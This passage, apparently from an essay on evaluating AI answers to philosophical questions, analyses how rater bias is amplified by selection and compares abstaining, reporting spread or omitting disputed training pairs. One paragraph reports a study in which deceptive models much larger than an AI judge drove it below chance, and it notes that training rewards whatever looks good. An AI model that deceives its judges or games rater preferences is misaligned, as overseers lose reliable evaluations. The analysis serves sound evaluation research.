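| Merit varies more ($\sigma_m = 1$, $\sigma_b = 0.5$, no noise) | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Bias varies more ($\sigma_m = 0.5$, $\sigma_b = 1$, no noise) | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| The same with noise ($\sigma_e = 2$) | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Bias varies more and works against merit (no noise) | −0.2 | 2.2 |

Most of the gain is real when answers differ widely in merit, but most of it is bias when they are all about equally good. Cleaner ratings double both the real gain and the gain from bias, as the second and third rows show. Removing noise and order effects therefore helps a developer find better answers, but also answers that benefit most from whatever the raters still get wrong.

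The last row shows the worrying case, in which the qualities that please raters tend to crowd out good reasoning and the winning answer is slightly worse than average. This could happen with the question about barely worthwhile lives, because an answer that expresses doubt and distinguishes between cases can hardly sound as certain as a flat "no".

Experiments by Qiu, Carroll and Allen provide evidence that models can exploit weak judges. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the AI judge, the judge did worse than random guessing. The researchers could detect this failure because the questions had correct answers. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay argued that philosophy is just one case of this general problem, where training rewards whatever looks good. That seems right, though the problem is unusually hard to detect afterwards in philosophy.

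Selection can also work against correct answers that sound strange. A podcast from Forethought, a research organisation, discusses the danger of locking in something mediocre by rejecting moral reasoning that seems weird to people. Some moral views that most people now accept would have seemed absurd to earlier raters. If each generation of AIs grades the next, as Bentham's Bulldog proposes, every later generation could inherit a prejudice of the first human graders.

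### Abstaining, reporting the spread, or leaving the item out

An evaluator who gets different verdicts under equivalent wordings can decline to name a winner. In Kohli's data, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those, whereas their majority vote was right on about 63% of the rest. Abstaining whenever the judges disagreed would therefore have raised accuracy, but it would have left more than two-thirds of the items without a verdict. Independent judges with the same average accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of their unanimous verdicts, so abstention leaves many of the shared errors in place. It also favors popular opinion, since it keeps only undisputed verdicts.

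Reporting the spread keeps more information than averaging. In the earlier example with three wordings, the average looked like a near tie, but the separate results show that the wording decides the winner. A reader who thinks one wording is closest to the real question can use the result for that wording. A narrow spread is less reliable than it seems, since all the wordings may share a slant. For a published evaluation, reporting the spread is usually better, perhaps with a rule, fixed in advance, that an answer wins only if it leads under every wording.

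Developers can't train a reward model on caveats, so they have to give the pair a label or leave it out. Labelling it a tie trains the model to score both answers equally, though nobody has shown that they deserve equal scores. Leaving it out avoids that claim and keeps the model from learning the raters' bias from this pair. But disputed pairs often involve the finest distinctions, and the model loses those examples. If the marks for particular steps stayed the same under every wording, developers could keep those marks and drop only the overall verdict.

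Leaving the pair out of the training data doesn't make the reward model neutral about it. If raters preferred confident answers in thousands of comparisons about cookery and travel, the reward model will probably score the confident answer about barely worthwhile lives higher too. Developers can check for this by having the reward model score confident and hesitant rewrites of the omitted answers, like those an evaluator can show to raters. They can see whether tone alone changes the score without knowing which argument is better.
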